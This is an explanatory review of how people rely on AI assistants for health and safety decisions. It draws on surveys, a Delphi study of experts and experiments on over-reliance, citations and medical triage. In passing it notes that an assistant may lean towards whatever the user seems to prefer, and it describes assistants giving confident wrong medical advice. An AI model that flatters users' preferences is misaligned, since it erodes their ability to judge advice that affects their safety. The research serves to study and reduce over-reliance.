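# Relying on AI assistants for personal safety: trust, dependence and delegated authority

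## What people hand over to AI assistants

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for tasks ranging from homework to tax forms. People also ask them about personal safety, including whether a symptom is an emergency, how to change the dose of a medicine, or what to do in a crisis at home. Some also use AI agents, which take actions through other software, such as sending mail, deleting files or paying a bill. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about how far people can sensibly rely on these systems, and about who should be held responsible when that reliance leads to harm.

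In an ordinary case, a man of 55 wakes at two in the morning with a tight feeling in his chest. It isn't severe, the hospital is forty minutes away, and he doesn't want to wake his wife over what may be heartburn. He asks an AI assistant on his phone whether it can wait until morning.

A man who asks an AI assistant about chest pain at night can hand over more or less of the problem. If he reads that the possible causes run from acid reflux to a heart attack and then decides for himself what to do, he hands over only the research. If the assistant says that it sounds like reflux and that he can see his doctor tomorrow, and he goes back to bed on that advice, he hands over the judgment too. He is still the one acting, and he can change his mind if the pain spreads to his arm. He hands over the action as well if he has connected an agent to his calendar, mail and bank card, and it books a clinic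 appointment for Thursday, orders antacids and cancels his morning meeting while he sleeps.

These three degrees differ in how easily the man can catch a mistake. When the assistant only gives him information, he can still judge it before acting. Once he follows its advice, he has mostly stopped judging it, but he can still notice his symptoms. When an agent acts for him, its mistake may take effect before he looks. The mistakes that are hardest to catch are not always the most dangerous, since an agent that books the wrong clinic does far less harm than one sentence of bad advice about a heart attack.

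### Terms

Everyday speech runs several ideas together here, and the evidence makes more sense with them apart.

- *Trust* is an attitude: the person thinks they can count on the assistant for a task. The man trusts it if he expects it to tell reflux from a heart attack.
- *Reliance* is behaviour, namely acting on what the assistant says or does. He relies on it when he goes back to bed because of its answer.
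- *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, or handing over a decision that one should have kept. He over-relies if he is having a heart attack and stays in bed on the assistant's word.
- *Deference* means putting the assistant's judgment above one's own, which can be reasonable or harmful. He defers if he feels that something is badly wrong and goes by the answer anyway.
- *Dependence* is a state in which a person copes badly with some part of life when the assistant is unavailable. He is dependent if, on a night when his phone is dead, he cannot decide whether to call for help.
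- *Delegated authority* is permission that a person gives an AI system to decide or act for them within some limits. He delegates when he tells the agent that it may book appointments and spend up to $50.

People may rely on an assistant they only half trust, for example at two in the morning when nobody else is awake. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice trusted such tools at least "a fair amount" for reliable health information. About three in ten had therefore asked for advice without that much trust.

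### How many people ask

The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026), which reports that more than 40 million people a day ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health care. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, do so each week. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), users also decode medical bills, look for overcharges and appeal insurance denials, so not all of the 40 million have a symptom. The count also excludes other companies' assistants.

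Surveys are a better guide to what share of the population uses AI for health. Besides KFF's poll, there are surveys by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*), West Health-Gallup (HealthLeaders, 2026, *Americans turning to AI to supplement healthcare visits*) and OpenAI itself (Bove, 2026, *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*).

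| Source | Date | What the question covered | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | February 24 to March 2, 2026 | Sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 22 to 28, 2026 | Ever use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health and medical reasons | 34% |
| HealthLeaders | Reported April 2026 | Have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
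| Bove | Reported January 2026 | Recently used AI tools for health or health care queries | Three in five |

The first three figures agree about as closely as differently worded questions allow. OpenAI's is roughly double, most likely because of its sample, which Axios described as ChatGPT users. The sample also makes a large difference in Pew's data. Half of chatbot users use them to work out what is causing symptoms, compared with a quarter of all adults, and the question sheet from the Pew Research Center (2026) shows that interviewers put the health question only to the 1,919 respondents who use chatbots. According to the same sheet, only 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot for anything in August 2024, about the share that now uses one for health.

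More people still consult doctors and search engines than AI. In KFF's poll, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, and 68% had used a search engine. Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, though, so some of the 68% were reading AI answers without asking for them.

In KFF's poll, 16% of adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. Pew's figure for the same purpose is 15%. In the KFF poll, 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, and 19% had asked it to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis.

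All of these figures count people who asked AI for advice. Whether people followed the advice is much harder to survey, and the closest measure is a KFF question about what they did afterwards. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about their mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked about a physical health matter and then not followed up. That 21% is an upper limit on one kind of over-reliance, and the true figure is probably well below it, because someone who asked about a sore throat may not have needed a doctor.

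Fewer people use AI for emotional support, and this use is more common among younger and uninsured adults. KFF found that 16% of adults had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year, and that 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. The share seeking mental health advice was 28% among adults under 30 and 8% among those 50 and older. It was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults, but the age and insurance gaps overlap because younger adults are more likely to lack insurance.

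About 41% of the people in KFF's survey who used AI for health information, or 13% of all adults, had also uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), dated July 23, announced that US users could begin connecting their medical records and Apple Health data directly. The man with the tight chest could then put his question to a system that has his medical history, which may well improve the answer and will probably make it harder to doubt.

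### Why people ask, and what they gain

Speed is the main reason people use AI for health. Of the AI health users KFF surveyed, 65% said wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason. Only 35% of people who use social media for health said the same when KFF asked them a similar question. They were as likely to say they wanted to learn from others with the same condition, which an assistant cannot offer in the same way.

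Embarrassment is another reason people take health questions to chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of adults, or about half of all chatbot health users, turn to chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In KFF's poll, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Yet 77% of the public worried about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, as did 65% of those who had uploaded their own. People can have this worry and still give a company information they want to keep from a doctor or spouse.

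Some people also turn to AI assistants because they have trouble getting care. Among users in KFF's survey, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% cited having no regular provider or no appointment as a major reason. Among users under 30, those shares were 29% and 38%, and a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 named cost. Of all users, 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

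Kikuchi and colleagues found that upper-income adults and college graduates are more likely than others to use chatbots for medical advice, so it would be a mistake to treat chatbots as mainly a doctor for the poor. For the minority who cannot get care, the alternative is nothing, so even mediocre advice can be a real gain. But these people are also the least likely to have a professional who will notice when the advice is bad.

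Most users think they benefit. In Pew's survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. In KFF's, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. More than half of the recent users in Gallup's data were doing their own research before or after seeing a doctor, so for them the assistant supplemented the visit. These figures reflect how helpful users found the answers, and measuring accuracy takes trials. A man who went back to bed on an assistant's advice and woke up well will call the answer helpful whether the assistant judged his case correctly or he was lucky.

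### What people want a human to decide

The same Pew survey of June 2026 also asked 3,488 adults whether they would give each of eight health care tasks to AI alone, to AI with a final human review, or not to AI at all (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, October 2026). Translating for a patient was the most acceptable task. For this, 52% would accept AI with human review, 26% would accept AI alone, and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more would let AI analyse and explain scans and lab tests with human review. Support was lower for decisions that directly drive a diagnosis or an insurance payment. Only 5% would let AI alone decide insurance claims, and 46% wanted no AI involvement in them.

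That last result, together with Axios' account of people using ChatGPT to fight insurance denials, suggests that people are happy enough to have AI help with their claims but object when an insurer uses it to make the final decision. Pew asked about AI inside the health care system, so its results are only a rough guide to what people would let their own assistant do.

People are more reluctant to hand over decisions about medicines. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. A majority also reserved emotional support for humans. The Pew respondents were similarly doubtful about emotional support. More of them thought that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness than thought they help (39% to 19%), with a narrower margin for stress (29% to 22%) and about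 three in ten unsure. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, and 49% of them expected harm from using chatbots for loneliness. KFF's users were more positive about their own experience, and 85% of those who had asked about mental health were at least somewhat satisfied.

General openness to AI in health care may be falling. In a January 2026 SSRS poll for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024.

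This is compatible with a third of the country asking chatbots about its health, partly because these are different people. Among adults who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% trusted it for health information, compared with only 18% of those who had not. Someone can also want an assistant's opinion at two in the morning and still want a doctor to make the diagnosis. The surveys cannot show whether people keep to that distinction when no doctor is available.

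### How experts rate the risk

Specialists in AI risk have named this problem and ranked it among other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds where experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks and involved 272 experts over three rounds, from September to November 2025.

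One of the 24 was "overreliance and unsafe use". It covers users who treat AI systems as people, trust them or rely on them in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence or to inappropriate relationships and expectations. It also covers harm from inappropriate use in critical situations, such as a medical emergency, and malicious actors who exploit users' trust. The delegation of key decisions falls mostly under a neighbouring risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy".

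Over-reliance ranked eighth when the experts each picked up to three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, but 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible reasons: some risks may be more salient to people outside their own field, or experts may care about things that the severity scale does not fully capture. The second is quite plausible, because the scale has ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy, but none for loneliness, lost skill or dependence. Its top level starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so harms that happen to people individually and in private will score low unless somebody adds up the cases.

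Although over-reliance ranked low, the panel gave it, like the other 23 risks, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These figures are hard to take literally, and Saeri and colleagues treat them as a summary of expert belief. They add that people who answer surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

A panel of experts rated health care's vulnerability to over-reliance at 4 out of 5. For nearly all the risks, they judged users highly or extremely vulnerable but at most moderately responsible for fixing the problem. They gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. One panellist wanted to put more of the blame on firms that build products on these models, because such firms have reasons to ignore effective safeguards.

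Another panellist raised several vulnerability ratings after deciding that the group had set them too low. This expert wrote that generative AI systems are a problem because they are "nearly accurate so the stakeholders lose their sense of suspicion over time". The man with the tight chest may have asked his assistant two hundred questions before this one and received good answers to nearly all of them.

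## How trust in an assistant turns into reliance

Two hundred good answers are a fair reason to trust an assistant, but mainly on the kinds of question it answered. A man with a tight chest who has mostly asked about recipes, invoices and his son's chemistry homework has learned little about how well the assistant tells reflux from a heart attack. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in an assistant matches how often it is right on a given kind of question. Someone who feels 90% sure of its answers about drug interactions is well calibrated if about 90% of them are right, and trusts it too much if only 60% are.

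Even people whose trust is well calibrated on average can follow wrong advice. Someone who correctly believes that nine in ten of an assistant's answers are right will still follow the wrong one unless something about it puts them off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They can fail by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance), which is just as dangerous when the advice is to go to hospital.

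### Four outcomes and two ratios

Researchers can measure this most cleanly when a person commits to an answer before seeing the assistant's. The informative cases are those where the two disagree and one of them is right. Suppose the man really is having a heart attack:

- He thinks it is heartburn, the assistant tells him to call an ambulance, and he calls. He has rightly switched.
- He thinks it is heartburn, the assistant tells him to call an ambulance, and he stays in bed. He has wrongly kept his own answer.
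- He thinks he needs an ambulance, the assistant suggests reflux, and he calls anyway. He has rightly kept his own answer.
- He thinks he needs an ambulance, the assistant suggests reflux, and he goes back to bed. He has wrongly switched.

Two standard ratios summarise how often people get this right:

- Relative AI reliance = rightly switched ÷ (rightly switched + wrongly kept)
- Relative self-reliance = rightly kept ÷ (rightly kept + wrongly switched)

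Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the assistant's answer when their own was wrong and the assistant's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the assistant's was wrong. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who copies every answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the assistant scores the reverse.

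### What 46 physicians did with an AI's answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited. CORA searches medical guidelines and a textbook and uses a language model to answer from what it finds. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

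Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. CORA looks clearly beneficial by this count, with nearly five helpful changes for every harmful one, but the two ratios are less favorable.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Responses | Switched | Did not switch | Ratio |
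|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 | 64.3% switched |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 17 | 31 | 64.6% held firm |

The physicians turned down good advice about as often as they gave in to bad advice, a little over a third of the time in each case. (The other six harmful changes happened when CORA was right and the physician moved away from the right answer anyway.)

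Copying CORA every time would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians did by using their judgment. It would also have lost all 48 of the right answers that CORA contradicted, whereas the physicians lost only 17. Blind copying therefore improves average accuracy whenever a system is better than its user, but average accuracy is a poor guide to safety if the few cases the system gets wrong are serious.

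Citations made the physicians more willing to follow CORA whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched in 76.9% of cases if they judged that at least one cited passage supported the answer, and in 34.0% if they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw some. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians did not reliably notice when a passage covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. Giving the citations some weight was still sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the rest.

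The finding about wrong answers rests on only 48 responses, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may already have been partly persuaded and judged them generously. Even the overall gain in accuracy is a little uncertain, because every physician saw every question twice and some might have corrected themselves without help.

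Lay users probably hold firm less often than these physicians did, but nobody gave lay users the same test, so it is hard to know how far the results carry over. The physicians were right 71% of the time on their own, whereas a lay user may have no first answer to defend. The physicians also had to read and rate every passage, which few people do at home. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Yet citations can influence people who never open them. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations raised non-experts' trust even when the experimenters had picked the citations at random.

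### Experiments with lay people

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, also published in NEJM AI), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people can tell good medical answers from poor ones. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Then 96 online participants each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

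| Who wrote the answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and their willingness to follow the advice showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate experiment, people who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time, no better than chance.

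These results are less damning than the study's title suggests. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, so some low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some with typing errors, so they are a weak benchmark. Participants also only imagined being patients, so they had no symptoms of their own to compare with the answer.

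Another experiment on AI medical advice, *But it sounded confident*, had a more encouraging result. Its participants generally trusted accurate advice and often recognised inaccurate advice as wrong. Accuracy affected their trust more than the chatbot's tone did. The two studies' results may differ because lay people can spot some medical errors much more easily than others.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied errors that people could have caught by thinking, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct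 answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short justification, to others.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers.

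Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. The 79.8% overstates the harm because it includes people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Nobody recorded a first answer, so these people can't be separated from those the chatbot misled. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot made people's answers worse. But some of those who followed it may have read its justification carefully and found it convincing, which is a different failing from accepting an answer with little scrutiny.

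In the same experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. In a second experiment, a 30-second time limit cut accuracy on the faulty puzzles from 20.4% to 12.1% among people who used the chatbot at least twice.

People who know they can't tell whether a chest pain is serious have a good reason to call someone who can. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to AI can take that awareness away. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, they declined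 36% without AI and 6% with it. In another, AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut correct answers from 28% to 10%. The results were similar whether people asked for the AI's answer or it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results.

These trivia questions were rigged against the AI, so they don't measure how often assistants mislead people in practice. But the AI was not a reliable adviser here, so reliability can't justify the participants' decision to follow it.

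### Which cues people go by

People who cannot judge the content of an answer rely on other features, which wrong answers often share with right ones. One such feature is fluency, because an answer that is easy to understand seems to come from someone who knows the subject. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, although the three kinds did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability score.

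The evidence is mixed on whether an assistant's stated confidence makes people rely on it more. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models rarely express uncertainty and that this increases reliance. In *But it sounded confident*, however, rewriting the advice in a tentative tone changed little, because participants tended to perceive the chatbot as confident either way. People may already assume a chatbot is confident before they read its advice.

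Past success is the most reasonable of these cues, though it worried the expert in the Delphi study who thought that nearly accurate systems wear down suspicion. It is a reliable guide only if people also find out about the failures. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants kept their confidence through a run of wrong answers because nobody told them which answers were wrong. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who ask AI about photos, cites earlier reports that new users trust such tools highly and accept answers without checking until they learn the common error patterns. Users who cannot see the errors will take much longer to learn these patterns, and may never learn them.

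### Tasks the user cannot check

A blind person who has an app read out a medicine label is relying on it fully. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024 as they used an app that ran on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Participants photographed something, heard a one-sentence description, and could then ask questions. They used the app to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens, even though the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on it alone.

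The app's opening descriptions were free of errors 91.8% of the time, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect, and 34.6% of those about text or graphics contained at least one invented detail. Some of the errors were in medicine doses, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Participants still rated their trust in the app's information at an average of 3.76 out of 5. In the same researchers' earlier study of an older and much less accurate app, users were often sceptical. It was reasonable for trust to rise as the technology improved, but a good description of a kitchen counter is weak evidence that the app can read the small print on a bottle.

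Participants usually gave low ratings because of errors they could discover. One was very dissatisfied after the app misread an airplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. But a user may never discover that the app misread a dose, and an undiscovered error doesn't lower their trust. A blind user of an object-recognition app said in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier for a blind person to notice.

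Many blind users know this and act on it. For medicines, participants in *Say It My Way* preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier work in which a second app's reading did not always settle the question. Asking a sighted person is safer but gives up some of the independence and privacy that made the app useful.

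A hiker who follows an assistant's suggested route will eventually find out whether it was any good, but by the time the path ends at a cliff, the hiker may be hours from the road with little daylight left. The hiker could usually have found out beforehand by checking a topographic map or calling a ranger station. Over-reliance for the hiker therefore mostly means skipping an available check, whereas the blind person may have no way to check without involving somebody else.

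### Personal questions with no verifiable answer

Neither ratio can be calculated for questions such as whether to leave a partner or quit a job, because nobody can sort the answers into right and wrong, even in hindsight. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes over-reliance much harder to define, and they look instead at what people ask the assistant to do. They distinguish requests for a verdict, where the user treats the AI as an "oracle", from requests for help in reaching one. For example, a user who asks "Should I leave him?" is requesting a decision, while one who asks for a good place to start still makes the decision themselves.

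Researchers analysed about 68,000 prompts from public collections and another 140,000 that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. Over time, the donors asked for a verdict in a growing share of their subjective personal questions. Participants had underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the figures. Their reaction offers a rough standard for over-reliance, since people can rely on an assistant more than they think they should even when nobody can call the advice wrong. But the 52 volunteers are not typical users, and the prompts do not show whether anyone followed the advice.

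Tossing a coin can be useful because, as Cheng and colleagues note, people's feelings about the result can reveal what they already wanted. An assistant does this less well because its specific, confident answer leaves the user less to work out, and it may lean towards whatever the user seems to prefer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, and that AI advice can sway moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent.

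Questions about personal safety often combine a factual question with a personal choice. Whether a partner's threats are a sign of serious danger is a factual question, and some people know far more about it than others. Whether to leave also depends on what the person wants and can bear. A user who gets one fluent answer to both may not notice that it goes beyond the facts.

### What reduces over-reliance

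Warnings are the simplest remedy. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google's AI search summaries showed no disclaimer when they first presented medical advice, although Google said it tells people in the summaries when it is important to seek expert advice. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who also worked on the study of low-accuracy medical answers, told Gregory that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust and make people engage more critically.

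Experiments give this idea little support, although it is plausible. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion, depending on the scenario. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that a disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. Todkar's study is weak evidence because it is a high-school student's survey of 52 people and its measure is doubtful. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold.

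Labeling answers as AI-written may even discourage warranted trust. When Shekar and colleagues attached labels at random, people trusted high-accuracy AI answers less if the label named an AI than if it named a doctor. The label made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy answers. A useful warning would lower trust in bad answers more than in good ones, which a notice on every answer cannot do.

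An assistant can reduce over-reliance by saying when it is unsure, if it is in fact less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Warren and colleagues review earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." had this effect. Such phrases may need to be blunt, because people readily mistake a tentative chatbot for a confident one.

Explanations are an unreliable safeguard against over-reliance. In the research that Warren and colleagues review, they sometimes help people use AI advice efficiently and sometimes make them accept wrong advice more often, since a system can produce a persuasive justification for a wrong answer. Sources look more promising. In one experiment, people over-relied less when answers included sources, but the researchers had chosen only sources with correct, high-quality information. The physicians who saw CORA's citations had no guarantee that the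 cited information was correct or high-quality.

Warren and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the underlying documents with a click. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who trusted the system less tended to go to the documents, while those who trusted it more, and so had more need to check it, tended to use its explanations.

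Feedback and rewards have the largest measured effect in these experiments. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Money alone had a smaller effect in one of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, raising correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. An assistant cannot give immediate feedback to someone who asks at night whether a pain is reflux, because nobody knows the answer yet.

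The last remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare with the advice and a reason to look closer when the two disagree. Chanda and colleagues had every physician do this, so their study cannot show how much it helped, but it did not prevent the 17 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Committing first also helps less when the user has no idea what the answer might be. And people dislike being slowed down. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites earlier research in which the designs that cut over-reliance most were the ones participants rated least favourably. A company that added this step to a health chatbot would make it slower, and speed was the main reason people used one in KFF's survey.

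## How medical advice gets lost between the assistant and the user

In most experiments on reliance, researchers give people a finished question and record whether they accept the assistant's answer. A man with a tight chest has to write the question himself, and he may not know which details matter. The assistant may not ask for the ones he leaves out. It then suggests a cause and a course of action, and he takes away part of what it wrote. Good medical knowledge can get lost at any of these steps.

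### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much medical advice gets lost between the assistant and the user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, such as a student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

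The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different AI model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most people used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, chose one of the five options for each, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

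When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned it while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
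| User named it afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the assistant users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Overall, about 43% of responses matched the doctors' choice, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The larger loss came at the end of the conversation. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but only about half as many users then named one.

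Choosing the right kind of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, and the models were worse at it. Working alone, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, so users who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would still have been wrong over 40% of the time. Some of those errors were small, such as choosing the emergency department when the doctors wanted an ambulance.

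Participants were also acting out an illness. Bean and colleagues note that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. The acting probably distorts the results in both directions, since participants could copy from a clear written description, while someone who is really ill can press on the sore spot and answer questions the description doesn't cover.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best ones. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better.

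Tests without human users are a poor way to measure how well people will do with an assistant's help. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When an AI model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results on each scenario barely predicted the results of real people. Much of the newer research tests stronger models without any lay users, so its results should also be read with caution.

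### What the user reports

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to find out where information went missing. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model.

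Leaving out one word may have changed GPT-4o's advice in the most serious case. Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one wrote that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly sent that participant to emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

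Sudden onset is a classic sign of such a bleed, so that detail reasonably changed the advice. But a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, and the first message already included enough to show that bed rest was the wrong advice. A doctor would at least have asked how the headache began.

Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. Such questions limit what the model is likely to discuss. If the man with the tight chest asks whether heartburn can last all night, he will probably get an accurate answer about heartburn, and he may never mention that he felt the same tightness on the stairs last week.

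### What the assistant asks

Doctors interview patients partly because patients don't know which symptoms are important, and an assistant could do the same. *SymptomAI* (2026), a much larger trial than Bean's, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States to five versions of a symptom conversation. The researchers hypothesized that at least one assistant instructed to ask follow-up questions would include the right diagnosis among its five most likely more often than an assistant that let the user lead. The trial tests the questioning on real people, but a better list of diagnoses helps only if the user then acts on it sensibly.

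The most impressive evidence for having AI ask questions comes from MAI-DxO, a system designed to do so. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how it starts with limited information about a case and decides what to ask and which tests to order. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them, and weigh what each test would add against its cost. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

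These are large gaps, though the comparison on the hardest cases is a little unfair to the doctors. In *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

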